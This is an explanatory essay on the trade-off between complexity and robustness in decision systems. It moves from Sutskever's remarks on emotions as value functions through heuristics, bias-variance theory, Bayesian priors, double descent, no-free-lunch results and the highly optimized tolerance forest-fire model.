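# The trade-off between complexity and robustness in evolved and engineered decision systems

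## What the trade-off is said to be, and the terms needed

The complexity-robustness trade-off is the idea that a complex decision system can do very well in the setting that shaped it, while a simple one does reasonably well in many settings, including ones nobody foresaw. People have applied the idea to rules of thumb, the feelings that guide animals and humans, and the goals that engineers give artificial agents.

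Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, briefly described the trade-off in November 2025 in *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel was impressed that emotions do so much for us while being fairly easy to understand. Sutskever agreed that they are simple and said there is a trade-off in which complexity can work well, but "simple things are very useful in a very broad range of situations". In his account, emotions evolved mostly in our mammal ancestors, with a little adjustment and some added social feelings in hominids. Sutskever thinks emotions still serve people in a world so unlike the old one because they are unsophisticated. He allowed for exceptions in addiction and, if it counts as an emotion, hunger.

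The remark draws on a comparison with reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which an agent learns by trial and error from a score. Sutskever had described a patient who lost all emotion through brain damage and could then hardly decide anything. He suggested that emotions act something like a "value function", an agent's running estimate of whether things are going well.

### Three claims in one

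This was a remark in conversation and it packs together several things that could be true or false separately. It helps to pull out three:

1. Simple rules predict well across many environments.
2. Natural selection left animals and people with simple reward signals, and those signals have lasted because they are simple.
3. People who design artificial agents should copy this.

Sutskever argued for the claim about evolution and gave the general claim about simple things as his reason. The advice to designers follows from applying the analogy. His own claim about design was more modest. He said that value functions should make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that engineers can do anything without them that they can do with them, just more slowly.

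The claim about evolution could be wrong in two ways. First, emotions might not be simple. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, says the picture of primitive emotion and sophisticated thought is wrong and an old prejudice of AI research. Second, emotions might be simple but last for some other reason, such as how well humans learn. Later in the same interview, Sutskever noted that people learn mathematics and programming reliably, although their ancestors never needed either. He inferred that humans have better learning machinery and are not just drawing on a complicated prior (what a learner assumes before it sees any data). If human learning is that good, it may be what keeps old emotions useful, and their simplicity may have little to do with it. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Second Interview With Ilya Sutskever*, a commentary on LessWrong,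 argues that people are less robust than Sutskever believes, and that in some key domains they do have complicated, specialized priors alongside a strong general ability to learn.

For designers, the argument also needs the premise that an engineer is in roughly the same position as natural selection. This is doubtful in some ways. An engineer can rewrite a reward function next week, so there is less reason to want one that lasts. But an artificial agent may search for loopholes much harder than any animal does, and it isn't obvious that a short list of goals has fewer loopholes.

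### Reward, value and a squirrel

Here, a heuristic is a decision rule designed or evolved to ignore part of the available information. For example, a squirrel uses one when it takes the first acorn above a certain size without comparing it with the others. Complexity is how much someone must specify or estimate before a system can run. It can be measured by the number of cues, free parameters (numbers that have to come from data), reward terms or lines of description.

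Reward functions and value functions are easy to confuse. A reward function is the rule that gives an agent its immediate signal of good or bad. A value function is the agent's learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation or action. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a squirrel whose only reward is satiation, the opposite of hunger. Suppose this squirrel has eaten well and finds an acorn in October. Eating the acorn would bring a little more satiation at once, while burying it would bring none and use energy, so burying is a bad move by the reward function alone. Burying can still have a high value, because the acorn will bring much more satiation in January.

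The usual formula adds up the expected rewards and shrinks the later ones by a discount factor γ, a number a little below 1:

V = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and E is the average over everything that might happen. Suppose eating the acorn now gives the full squirrel a reward of 0.2, digging gives −0.1, and eating the acorn ten steps later, when the squirrel is hungry, gives 1. If γ is 0.98 and the acorn has an 80% chance of still being there, burying it is worth −0.1 + 0.8 × 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.55, so the squirrel should bury it. If jays move into the wood and cut that chance to 20%, the value of burying falls to about 0.06, and the squirrel should eat the acorn now.

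The reward function is the same in both cases, but the correct value estimate has changed, and the squirrel has to learn this by losing some acorns. So an agent with a fixed and very simple reward can keep up with a changing world, provided that its value function keeps learning. The adaptation happens in the value function rather than in the simple reward, which makes it hard to credit the agent's whole success to simplicity.

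The learner may also be far more complex than the reward. To stay fed, the squirrel has to tell good nuts from bad, handle them on branches in wind and snow, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places, and bluff rivals about them. Silver and colleagues argue that simple rewards in complex environments can produce such sophisticated abilities, and even that many different rewards would produce much the same ones. The squirrel is a thought experiment, but they also cite a working case, DeepMind's board game program AlphaZero. Its reward is 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. From this it learned new opening sequences in Go, and the same method worked for chess and shogi.

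A board game is an easy setting for such a reward, though, because the score matches exactly what the designers wanted and the program can lose any number of games without harm. Silver and colleagues grant that some knowledge has to be innate in nature, where a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Counting the terms in a reward doesn't show how much knowledge must be innate.

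Emotions could be classed as rewards or as value estimates. Sutskever illustrated a value function with a chess player who loses a piece and can tell at once, without finishing the game, that something went wrong. Fear seems to work a bit like this, since it comes before the injury. But value functions are ordinarily learned, and Sutskever suggested that evolution hard-coded the way emotions shape human values. Patel was unsure whether "value function" or "reward function" was the better name for what the older parts of the brain contribute. The choice affects what would count as evidence. If emotions are rewards, the useful comparison is between agents with few and many goals, but if they are value estimates, it is between agents with crude and refined forecasts.

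Sutskever raised a related puzzle about how to count complexity. A taste for food that smells good is easy to explain, because smell starts with a chemical and the genome could connect the sensor to the brain's dopamine neurons. Good standing among one's fellows has no such sensor, so a large part of the brain has to work out from scattered hints whether one has it, yet people care about it very reliably. Sutskever considered the guess that the genome marks a fixed location in the cortex as the thing to care about, but rejected it because people who lose half their brain in childhood still have all the usual regions, crowded into the remaining half. He knew of no good hypothesis. The drive is simple if one counts only its short reward term, "be well regarded", but it is among the most complex things a person has if one counts the machinery needed to detect whether it is satisfied.

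### Robust to what?

"Robust" also needs splitting up, because a system can hold up against one kind of trouble and collapse under another.

*Robustness to noise* means that performance holds up when the agent learned its rule from a small or noisy sample. *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) describes earlier simulations by Johnson and Payne that included a rule for choosing between gambles. The rule treats every outcome as equally likely and picks the gamble with the best payoffs on that assumption. Bad estimates of the probabilities can't hurt it because it doesn't use them. In the simulations, the rule was quite accurate when the outcomes of each gamble had fairly similar probabilities, but its accuracy dropped markedly when the probabilities were more unequal. Anyone who knew the rule could also exploit it by offering a gamble with a one-in-a-million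 chance of an enormous prize.

*Robustness to change* means that a rule still performs well when the environment differs from the one it came from. Suppose a squirrel judges acorns by their density. Rot makes an acorn lighter in any forest, so the rule should work in new forests too. But if the squirrel set its cutoff after handling only three acorns, the cutoff is probably wrong, and the squirrel will make mistakes in its own forest as well as in others. And if someone paid people to gather dense acorns, some of them would fill the shells with sand.

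*Robustness to optimization* means that a measure still tracks what it was meant to track when an agent works hard to score well on it. Winning at Go has this property for a program designed to win, because more wins are what its designers want, however hard it works to get them. But a handful of games is weak evidence of which of two closely matched players is stronger, and winning would be a poor measure for a program meant to play encouraging games with a beginner.

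Tests of AI models can lack this last property. Sutskever suspected that companies unintentionally design training tasks that resemble the public tests. He thought this might partly explain why some models get excellent scores but, when asked to fix a bug, alternate between two bugs. He compared these models to a student who practices competitive programming for 10,000 hours. He and Patel both expected a student who does very well after 100 hours to have a better career. A contest score is probably a fairly good measure of general programming talent among students who practice a moderate amount, but a worse one for someone who has spent years on contests alone. A bigger test would reduce the noise in the scores but wouldn't fix this problem.

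Sutskever's remark about emotions in a changed world concerns robustness to change. The best-developed theory in favor of simple rules, which weighs bias against variance, mainly concerns robustness to noise. Addiction looks more like a failure under optimization, since the drug delivers the signal without the benefit that the signal used to track. Evidence about one kind of robustness doesn't settle questions about the others.

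### Simple because it is cheap, or simple because it is better?

The idea that organisms get by on simple rules is much older than the interview. In 1955 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, attacked the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows all the options, can attach a payoff to every outcome, and picks the best. Simon saw no evidence that people do these computations, or even can, when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a much cruder payoff, in which an outcome is either satisfactory or not. For example, someone selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes an offer that reaches it.

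Simon answered the objection that a rational seller would prefer $25,000 to $16,000 by noting that offers often arrive one at a time, so the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. In other cases, the crude payoff may be a good enough approximation to the finer one. In this procedure, one sets an aspiration level and stops at the first option that meets it. Simon came to call it satisficing, after a Northumbrian word for satisfying.

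A shortcut can greatly reduce the number of possibilities to examine. Simon estimated that sixteen moves in the middle of a chess game, eight on each side, allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. By looking only for clearly won positions and checking the replies that might spoil them, he cut the number to fewer than 100 in each of the two positions he tried. He noted that the shortcut works only if the game has enough positions that a player can recognize as won. Two chess positions illustrate the idea but hardly test it. Still, his point that a simple rule succeeds only in an environment that suits it has held up well.

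Simon thought of such rules as rough approximations that organisms must use because their information and computing power are limited. Later psychologists developed this into what is now the accuracy-effort view, on which a simple rule reduces effort but is less accurate. Payne and colleagues measured effort by breaking each decision strategy into elementary steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers, and counting the steps. They then ran ten strategies on simulated choices, from picking at random to a full calculation that weights and adds everything. Some heuristics came close to the accuracy of the full calculation with much less effort, and under time pressure several did clearly better than it. One likely reason is that a short procedure is closer to finished when time runs out.

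No single heuristic did well in all conditions. In earlier simulations by Johnson and Payne, removing options that were plainly worse than another option reduced the accuracy of certain heuristics almost to chance. A person who wants to be accurate with little effort therefore needs several simple rules and a way to choose among them. Two experiments by Payne and colleagues found that people do shift strategies as the problem and the time limit change. This complicates the claim that simple rules predict well across environments, because much of the robustness here comes from switching between rules, and the mechanism for switching adds complexity.

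The stronger claim is that a simple rule can be more accurate than a complex one even when information is freely available and time is unlimited. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Henry Brighton call this a less-is-more effect in *Homo Heuristicus* (2009). They argue that there is typically a point beyond which more information or computation makes predictions worse, though the least informed rule isn't always the most accurate. They attribute the effect to overfitting, in which a flexible method fits accidents in the data it has already seen, so it matches that data closely but predicts new cases less well.

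The simulations by Payne and colleagues were not designed to test whether simple rules can be more accurate than a full calculation or only save effort. The simulated choosers were given the true probabilities instead of having to estimate them from a sample, so the full calculation could not overfit and could lose only when time was short. A test would have to let both kinds of rule learn from limited data, without a time limit, and score them on cases they haven't seen. Faster computers weaken the reason for using simple rules if those rules only save effort, but do not remove it if the rules can also be more accurate, though more data might.

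## Statistical theory: when ignoring information lowers error

Statisticians explain how a simple rule can beat a full calculation by splitting a method's error into parts. Imagine drawing many samples of the same size, letting the method learn from each one, and collecting its predictions. The bias is the gap between the average of those predictions and the truth. The variance is the average squared distance of the single predictions from their own average, so it is large when the answer depends a lot on which sample happened to turn up. Noise is the part of the outcome that no method could predict. For squared error, the parts add up:

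total error = bias² + variance + noise

This works because a prediction's error is its difference from the average prediction plus the average prediction's difference from the truth. Squaring that sum gives two squares and a cross term, which averages to zero because the predictions' differences from their own average cancel out.

### A neighbor's guess

Suppose Ana has moved to a new city and wants to know how long her bus ride takes on average. The true average is 43 minutes, and single rides vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. A neighbor tells her it takes 40 minutes.

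If Ana believes the neighbor, her estimate has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its squared error is 9. If she ignores the neighbor and averages her own first n rides, her estimate has no bias and a variance of 100/n, so its expected squared error is also 100/n. After five rides that error is 20, much worse than the neighbor's 9. After 11 rides it is 9.09, still slightly worse. After 12 it is 8.33, and from then on Ana should trust her own average. If she wants to predict tomorrow's ride, noise adds 100 to both errors and doesn't change which is smaller.

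The neighbor's estimate does better at first because it is nearly right. If the neighbor had said 20 minutes, the estimate would be just as simple to use, but its squared error would be 529, more than the error from relying on a single ride.

Much of the dispute over heuristics is about a third option, in which Ana takes the midpoint between the neighbor's number and her own average. This halves both the bias of the neighbor's number and the spread of her average, so the squared error is (9 + 100/n)/4. After 11 rides it is about 4.5, half the error of either method alone. The midpoint has a lower error than both methods from 4 rides to 33. After 100 rides its error is 2.5, compared with 1 for her own average.

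### Temperatures and a burglar

Gigerenzer and Brighton illustrate the same thing with London's daily temperatures in 2000. They fitted polynomials to random samples of 30 days and used them to predict the temperatures on the other days. A polynomial of higher degree can bend more often and has more numbers to estimate. Higher degrees fit the sampled days better, but the error on the other days fell only until degree 4 and then rose.

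London's true temperature pattern is unknown, so the researchers also invented a location where the true curve had degree 3, which let them measure bias and variance separately. Straight lines and degree-2 curves had substantial bias because they can't match the true shape. Curves of degree 3 or more had no bias, but their variance kept rising with the degree. Degree-2 curves still predicted better than degree-10 curves, because their bias added less error than the degree-10 curves' extra variance.

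The London example is limited evidence for simplicity. The best curve was fairly simple but not the simplest, and a straight line can't follow the rise and fall of temperature over a year. The new days also came from the same year as the sample, so the example tests robustness to noise and provides little evidence about robustness to change.

*Statistical foundations of ecological rationality* (Brighton, 2020) compares two methods of estimating where a burglar lives from the locations of the crimes. The burglar committed 15 burglaries in Baltimore County, Maryland, while living at one address. The first method takes the average position of the crimes. The second uses the finding that offenders commit fewer crimes the farther they are from home to compute the probability that the burglar lives in each cell of the map. With all 15 crimes, the second method lands almost exactly on the burglar's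 home, while the average position is about 1.5 kilometers off.

Brighton then gave both methods random subsets of the crimes. With fewer than nine crimes, the average position was closer to the burglar's home than the probability method's estimate. Its bias was high throughout, because this burglar didn't live in the middle of the crimes, but its variance was very low. The probability method had a large variance when it had few crimes. These results come from only one burglar, and the larger subsets overlap almost completely, which makes both methods look steadier than they would be with new crimes.

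### Take-the-best in two invented worlds

Take-the-best is a heuristic for judging which of two things has more of something, such as which of two cities has more people. It checks one cue at a time, starting with the most valid, and decides by the first cue that tells the two apart. A cue's validity is the share of pairs it gets right among those it tells apart.

Gigerenzer and Brighton compared it with a "greedy" version that does more computation to order the cues. After choosing the first cue, the greedy version sets aside the pairs that cue has decided, recalculates the validity of the other cues on the remaining pairs, and repeats this for each later cue. On tasks of this kind, its accuracy is close to that of neural networks and decision trees, so it can stand in for them.

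They ran both versions in two artificial environments. The first is called the Guttman environment, after a type of rating scale. With five cues, the lowest object has the cue values 00001, the next has 00011, then 00111, and so on up to 11111. Whenever a cue differs between two objects, it correctly indicates which is higher, and the cues are highly redundant. Take-the-best performed better in this environment.

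A likely reason is that when several cues look identical in a small sample, using one of them leaves the greedy version with no undecided pairs on which to judge the others. Take-the-best judges every cue separately, so it still rates the others as perfectly valid and can use them to judge new objects.

In the second environment, every combination of cue values occurs once, and an object's score is the number that its cues form in binary. With three cues, 011 is worth 3 and 100 is worth 4, so the first cue always outweighs the rest combined. Take-the-best performed worse than the greedy version in this environment, even though it is unbiased there and the environment seems ideal for a rule that decides by one cue.

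The validities help explain why. The first cue has a validity of 1, the second 0.75 and the third 0.625, but the fifth and sixth have validities of only about 0.53 and 0.52. A small sample can't reliably show which of those two is better, or even that either is better than chance. But the sixth cue is always right on the pairs that the first five leave tied, and the greedy version evaluates it on exactly those pairs.

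In both environments, nearly all of the difference in accuracy came from variance. In the second environment, the procedure with more computation had lower variance, contrary to the common assumption that simpler procedures have lower variance. Brighton and Gigerenzer, in *Homo heuristicus and the Bias–Variance Dilemma* (2012), describe take-the-best as a bet that ignoring the dependencies between cues will keep variance low. They think the bet is often good in natural environments, especially when observations are few and noisy, but say it is rarely if ever true that any one statistical model is universally superior.

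### Tallying as an extreme prior

Parpart, Jones and Love raise the main objection to this account in *Heuristics as Bayesian inference under extreme priors* (2018). They accept that heuristics sometimes beat regression but deny that ignoring information is the reason. Their mathematical argument is easiest to follow for tallying, the heuristic that counts the cues in favor of each option and gives them equal weight.

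Suppose the task is to predict which of two soccer teams will win. Each cue is +1 if it favors the first team, −1 if it favors the second and 0 if it favors neither. Ordinary linear regression multiplies each cue by a weight, adds up the results, and picks the first team if the total is positive. It chooses the weights w that minimize the squared error on past matches:

‖y − Xw‖²

Here y is the list of past results, X is the table of cue values, and the bars with the small 2 mean the sum of squares. With few matches, these weights can have a large variance.

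Ridge regression is a standard remedy. It adds a penalty for large weights and minimizes

‖y − Xw‖² + θ‖w‖²

If θ is 0, this is ordinary regression. As θ grows, the weights shrink toward zero. In Bayesian terms, the penalty is equivalent to believing, before seeing any matches, that each weight comes from a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation η. The penalty θ equals σ²/η², where σ² is the variance of the errors in the results. A small η is therefore a strong prior, and only very clear data will move the weights away from zero.

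Parpart and colleagues then assume that the direction of each cue is known. A higher league position may not help predict a win, but it shouldn't predict a loss. So they cut off the half of the bell curve with the wrong sign and call the result the half-ridge model.

As the prior gets stronger, the half-ridge model weights cues more equally. Suppose that in ten past matches, league position picked the winner nine times and playing at home did so six times, that the two cues are uncorrelated, and that σ is 1. With η at 1, the model gives league position a weight of about 0.73 and home advantage about 0.32, a ratio of 2.3 to 1. Lowering η strengthens the prior, so the ratio falls to 1.3 to 1 at η = 0.1 and 1.03 to 1 at η = 0.01.

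The weights become equal because the influence of the past matches shrinks faster than the weights themselves. When η is small, the matches shift each weight by an amount roughly proportional to η², while the ban on wrong signs keeps the average of each weight at about 0.8η, whatever happened in the matches. As η approaches zero, η² becomes negligible next to η, so all the weights approach the same tiny size. This shared size doesn't matter, because the choice depends only on the sign of the total. In the limit, the model counts cues for and against, which is tallying.

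Ordinary regression (with the right signs) and tallying are the two ends of a scale of prior strength. Tallying corresponds to an infinitely strong prior, so no amount of data could change its weights. Parpart and colleagues argue that tallying does well when that prior suits the environment, and that a prior of finite strength should do better still because it allows learning from the data. An intermediate prior beat tallying on all 20 real data sets they used. Regression also beat tallying when it too was given the right cue directions, which suggests that much of its usual trouble with small samples comes from getting those directions wrong.

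Parpart and colleagues derive take-the-best from a second model, whose prior suppresses information about how the cues are correlated. In the limit, the model weights each cue by its own validity alone. This derivation is less natural. The model has to treat one outcome as several copies, one for each cue, which they admit makes it misspecified. The prior also doesn't produce single-cue decisions, so they add a separate rule for that. With a majority rule instead, the same model becomes tallying.

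Their general conclusion is that discarding information is never optimal. This follows if the Bayesian model is correctly specified, because a reasoner with the right prior already gives weak evidence appropriately little weight. Their simulations support the conclusion less strongly than they seem to, because the researchers tried many strengths of prior and saw afterward which one predicted best, whereas a person facing ten soccer matches has to choose a strength beforehand.

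### What if nobody knows the right prior?

The two sides agree on quite a lot. Gigerenzer and Brighton themselves list ridge regression among the methods that gain by accepting some bias. The two sides disagree about whether a mind should ignore weak information or only give it less weight.

Brighton makes the general case for heuristics. A method is optimal only relative to an assumed model of how the data arose, and nobody has that model for burglars or stock prices. A Bayesian can express this uncertainty with further probabilities, but has no better basis for choosing them. Brighton prefers to compare how well different methods predict, without assuming anything about how the data arose. He doesn't claim that simple methods must predict best, and notes that averaging the predictions of many complex models can also reduce variance.

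Ana's bus ride supports this reply only in part. The ideal weight on her own average is 9/(9 + 100/n), where 9 is the square of the neighbor's 3-minute error. If she knew that the neighbor's estimate was 3 minutes too low, she could just add 3. But she can do better than either estimate alone without knowing the ideal weight. From 4 rides to 33, averaging the two estimates equally gave a lower error than using only one, and it didn't require knowing the neighbor's error. Not knowing the right prior is therefore a weaker reason to throw data away than it first appears.

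*Robust priors for regularized regression* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Jones and Love, 2020) turns this into a practical method. Standard ridge regression pulls the weights toward zero, which is an odd starting point when there is good reason to think the cues matter. The paper's method pulls them toward the heuristic's weights instead. Setting the penalty far too high does little harm, because the method then returns the heuristic. The paper also tests the idea on simulated brain scans, where the true weights were known. A crude estimate that lumps most events together was more accurate than the full model, and a moderate pull toward the crude estimate was more accurate than either.

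This narrows the case for ignoring information entirely. That case is strongest when collecting or combining the information takes substantial resources, or when data are so scarce that even limited use of the information increases error.

Brighton also points out that environments shift. Different kinds of cases may come up, or the cues may come to mean something different. The first kind of change can cause very large errors in flexible methods. A degree-12 curve fitted to temperatures from January to September may well predict absurd temperatures for October. The second kind doesn't favor simple rules as clearly. Suppose that after Ana has stopped measuring, roadworks change the average bus ride by an unpredictable amount, equally likely to be up or down. This adds the same expected error to her average and to the neighbor's number, so the crossover stays where it was. Frequent change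 does favor the neighbor's number indirectly, because Ana may never collect 12 rides that are still relevant, although the neighbor's number also goes out of date.

Applying this theory to evolved drives raises a further problem. Variance depends on what a method has to estimate, so a fixed rule can be any length without adding variance. A list of a thousand inborn responses has no variance during an animal's life, because the animal doesn't learn any of them. A newborn gazelle that runs from lions, for example, has a strong and quite specific prior. If there is a statistical reason for the list to be short, it has to come from natural selection, which had to tune the entries over many generations with noisy results.

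### Networks that fit everything

Large neural networks often predict well with far more parameters than observations, although the polynomial example suggests that they should predict terribly. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained ordinary image networks on pictures with random labels, and the networks learned the labels perfectly. When trained on the real labels, the same networks did well on new pictures, even though they were flexible enough to memorize all the training data.

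In *Reconciling modern machine-learning practice and the classical bias–variance trade-off* (2019), Belkin, Hsu and colleagues gave the name "double descent" to a pattern in how a model's error changes with its size. As a model grows, its error on new cases first falls and then rises, which matches the textbook account. The error peaks around the point where the model is just large enough to fit its training data exactly, then falls again as the model grows further, sometimes below its earlier minimum.

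Plain linear regression can show the peak and the second fall. Suppose an outcome depends equally on 200 independent cues that follow bell curves, with no noise, and that there are 100 cases to learn from. The model may use only some of the cues. If many sets of weights fit the cases exactly, it takes the set with the smallest sum of squares. Scale the outcome so that always guessing the average gives an expected squared error of 1. A formula that Belkin, Hsu and Xu published in *Two models of double descent for weak features* (2020) then gives these errors on new cases:

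| Cues in the model | Expected squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 1.52 |
| 90 | 6.05 |
| 110 | 5.50 |
| 150 | 1.01 |
| 200 | 0.50 |

With 100 cues, the expected error is infinite. Only one set of weights fits the 100 cases, and those weights must also account for the effects of all the missing cues, so some become enormous. With 200 cues, infinitely many sets fit, and the fitting procedure can select one with moderate weights. This model, the largest in the table, has twice as many parameters as cases and the lowest error.

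The example favors the large model because all 200 cues matter. If only ten did, someone who knew which ten could predict the outcome perfectly with ten weights. Still, the example shows why the number of parameters is a poor measure of complexity. The model with 200 cues has more parameters than the model with 100, but much smaller weights. The rule for choosing among the sets of weights that fit the data is ridge regression with a penalty close to zero. In reinforcement learning, a lower discount factor can restrain value estimates in a related way.

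In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), Andrew Gordon Wilson recommends using a very flexible model with a soft preference for simple solutions, rather than setting a hard limit on what the model can express. One example is a polynomial of degree 150 with heavier penalties on the higher powers. It gives sensible curves for both simple and complicated data, though it can also fit pure noise. With that kind of penalty, the degree of the polynomial would matter much less than it did in the London example. Wilson's recommendation is close to what Parpart and colleagues say about heuristics.

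Neural networks also seem to be biased toward simple rules, even without an explicit penalty for complexity. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues studied small networks that answer yes or no to combinations of seven yes-or-no inputs. The 128 combinations allow 2¹²⁸ possible rules, about 3 × 10³⁸. A network with random parameters is far more likely to produce a rule with a short description than a typical rule. When the researchers weakened this bias by changing the scale of the random parameters, the networks generalized worse if the rule to be learned was simple. These networks are tiny compared with a modern language model, so the result is better evidence about the mechanism than about its strength in the largest systems.

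Ockham's razor, the old advice to prefer simple explanations, therefore survives in a changed form. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (2025), by Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, including Gigerenzer, reviews the success of very complex models in areas such as protein folding and climate forecasting. It concludes that science sometimes needs complex models and that parsimony is an imperfect proxy for what people want from a model, such as accurate predictions or ease of interpretation. This complicates the trade-off between complexity and robustness, because a system can be very large by one measure and simple by another, and its performance on new cases may depend on the second.

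### No free lunch

In *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996), David Wolpert proved a limit on the advantage of any rule. All learning methods have the same average accuracy on cases they haven't seen when every possible relationship between cues and outcomes is weighted equally. This is one of several results known as no-free-lunch theorems.

A small example makes this less surprising. Suppose acorns differ in three yes-or-no features, so there are eight kinds, and a squirrel has tried five of them. Each of the other three kinds may be good or bad, which leaves eight possible worlds. Whatever the squirrel predicts, it gets all three kinds right in one of these worlds, two right in three, one right in three and none right in one. Its average across the eight worlds is 1.5 out of 3, the same as tossing a coin. This holds whether the squirrel uses take-the-best,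 a neural network, or a rule that predicts the opposite of what it has learned.

So nobody can defend the claim that simple rules are best in every logically possible environment, and the same is true of complex rules and every fixed prior. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues make this point about heuristics, and they compare choosing a heuristic to choosing a Bayesian prior. The theorems also limit the claim that more information is always better. Using more data well requires a prior that roughly fits the world, and in a world without any pattern, the five acorns contain no information about the other three.

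The no free lunch theorems don't rule out Sutskever's weaker claim that simple things work in a very broad range of situations. They weight every possible world equally, and almost all of those worlds have no patterns to learn. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2024) that real data are far more regular. They also found that language models are more likely to generate sequences with short descriptions, even before training. If most situations that animals and machines meet are regular, a single learner biased toward simplicity could do well in most of them. But that learner could have billions of parameters and need not resemble a rule of thumb.

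## Systems theory: when added complexity protects a system and when it makes it fragile

There are statistical reasons to keep a predictor simple when data are scarce, but engineers and biologists who study whole machines and organisms often think complexity keeps those systems working. *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* (Csete and Doyle, 2002) uses the example of the Boeing 777, which has about 150,000 subsystem modules and roughly 1,000 computers. With nearly all of those modules removed, the plane would have about the same lift, mass and cruising speed in a wind tunnel, but it would lack the control systems it needs for real flight.

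Csete and Doyle make a similar argument about the bacterium *E. coli*, which has about 4,000 genes, although minimal cellular life needs only a few hundred. They think the extra genes are probably there for regulatory networks that keep the cell working when conditions vary. This is plausible, but the number of genes alone doesn't establish it, since a cell might also carry genes that do little for it.

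Alderson and Doyle (2010) argue in *Contrasting Views of Complexity and Their Implications For Network-Centric Infrastructures* that complexity in highly organized systems arises mainly to create robustness but also brings new ways to fail.

On its first flight, the Ariane 5 rocket carried a backup flight computer. A software fault crashed the main computer shortly after launch, but the backup had already crashed for the same reason. The backup protected the rocket against a broken part but not against a bug that both computers shared. The bug was in code left over from Ariane 4 that this phase of the flight didn't need, so simpler software would have prevented the loss.

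### A forest planted for one pattern of lightning

The physicist Jean Carlson and the control theorist John Doyle gave this idea a mathematical form in 1999. In *Highly Optimized Tolerance*, they study systems that design or natural selection has tuned for high output despite a known hazard. Their example is an imaginary forest on a grid of 32 by 32 cells, each with a tree or empty. One spark lands, and it is more likely to land in some areas than in others. If it hits a tree, the fire burns that tree and every tree connected to it through neighboring trees. The aim is to maximize the yield:

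yield = share of cells with trees − average share burned

Random planting works poorly. On a very large grid, once trees fill about 59% of the cells, a connected mass of trees spans the grid, and further planting lowers the yield.

Carlson and Doyle instead added one tree at a time, always in the cell that gave the highest expected yield. Firebreaks appeared even though the procedure had no rule for creating them. To see why, suppose one empty cell separates two patches of 20 trees, and each patch has a 5% chance of being where the spark lands. The expected loss is 2 trees. Planting a tree in the gap would create a single patch of 41 trees with a 10% chance of burning, for an expected loss of 4.1. This would add one tree but increase the expected loss by 2.1, so the gap should stay empty. If each patch had only a 1% chance of a spark, filling the gap would increase the expected loss by 0.42,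 so the extra tree would be worth planting.

The procedure makes many small patches of trees where sparks are common and a few large ones where sparks are rare. It gave yields above 0.9 because trees could fill most of the land while the fires most likely to start stayed small.

The same layout does badly if sparks start landing elsewhere. Suppose a forest of 1,000 trees has 50 patches of 10 trees on its western side and one patch of 500 on its eastern side. If 99% of sparks land in the west, the average fire burns about 15 trees. About the same length of firebreak could divide the forest into 32 equal patches, and the average fire would then burn about 31 trees. But if sparks become equally likely on both sides, the average fire burns 255 trees in the specialized layout and still about 31 in the evenly divided one.

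A small flaw can also do great damage. A single tree growing in a firebreak, for example, lets the fire through. Carlson and Doyle call such systems "robust yet fragile" because they withstand the disturbances that shaped them but are very sensitive to flaws and to other disturbances. In *Complexity and robustness* (2002), they argue that the two properties reinforce each other and are not accidents of evolution or engineering.

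Natural selection can produce this fragility too. Zhou, Carlson and Doyle (2002), in *Mutation, specialization, and hypersensitivity in highly optimized tolerance*, simulated a population of up to 1,000 small forests that reproduced, mutated and competed for space. The fitness of the "hares" depended on how well they survived the latest spark, and that of the "tortoises" on their average yield over all possible sparks. The hares lost their firebreaks in the corner where sparks were rare, which let them grow more trees and crowd out the tortoises, until a spark hit that corner and killed almost all the hares. The tortoises then spread, but the surviving hares soon took over again.

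### Is the fragility necessary?

In the same model, a designer can apparently avoid much of the fragility with little loss of yield. In *Optimal design, robustness, and risk aversion*, Newman, Girvan and Farmer (2002) gave very large fires extra weight, as a cautious forester might. On a grid of 128 by 128 cells, this reduced the average yield only from 0.904 to 0.900, or to 0.888 with stronger caution, and it ruled out losing the whole forest. They expected cautious designs to also cope better when sparks moved or barriers broke, because the largest patches are smaller, but they didn't test this. They warned that caution could reduce performance more in other models.

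A second criticism is that complex systems rarely have a single designer. In *Noncooperatively Optimized Tolerance*, Vorobeychik, Mayo and colleagues (2011) divided the forest among owners who each cared only about their own trees. With a moderate number of owners, the firebreaks were spread almost evenly, because each owner also needed protection from fires next door. When the researchers moved the center of the lightning strikes, forests with 16 to 1,024 owners suffered much less than the forest with one owner. In many of the settings they tried, total yield minus the cost of planting stayed fairly close to the best possible when there were fewer than 256 owners.

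These forests devoted more land to firebreaks than the single owner's forest did, so their robustness didn't come from having fewer protective parts. But their layout was simpler, because an evenly spaced grid of firebreaks takes one line to describe, whereas a layout fitted to the local lightning needs a detailed map.

Highly optimized tolerance does less well as a model of real forests. It predicts that fires ten times as large are about 32 times rarer, but Newman and colleagues cite measurements in which they are only about 3 times rarer. Both patterns are power laws, in which frequency falls as a fixed power of size. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that Carlson and Doyle had to assume three other power laws to derive the one their model predicts. These are serious objections to the model as an explanation of fire sizes, but they don't affect the argument about moved sparks. Carlson and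 Doyle call power laws the least important feature of their model and say the model is at best remotely connected with forest management.

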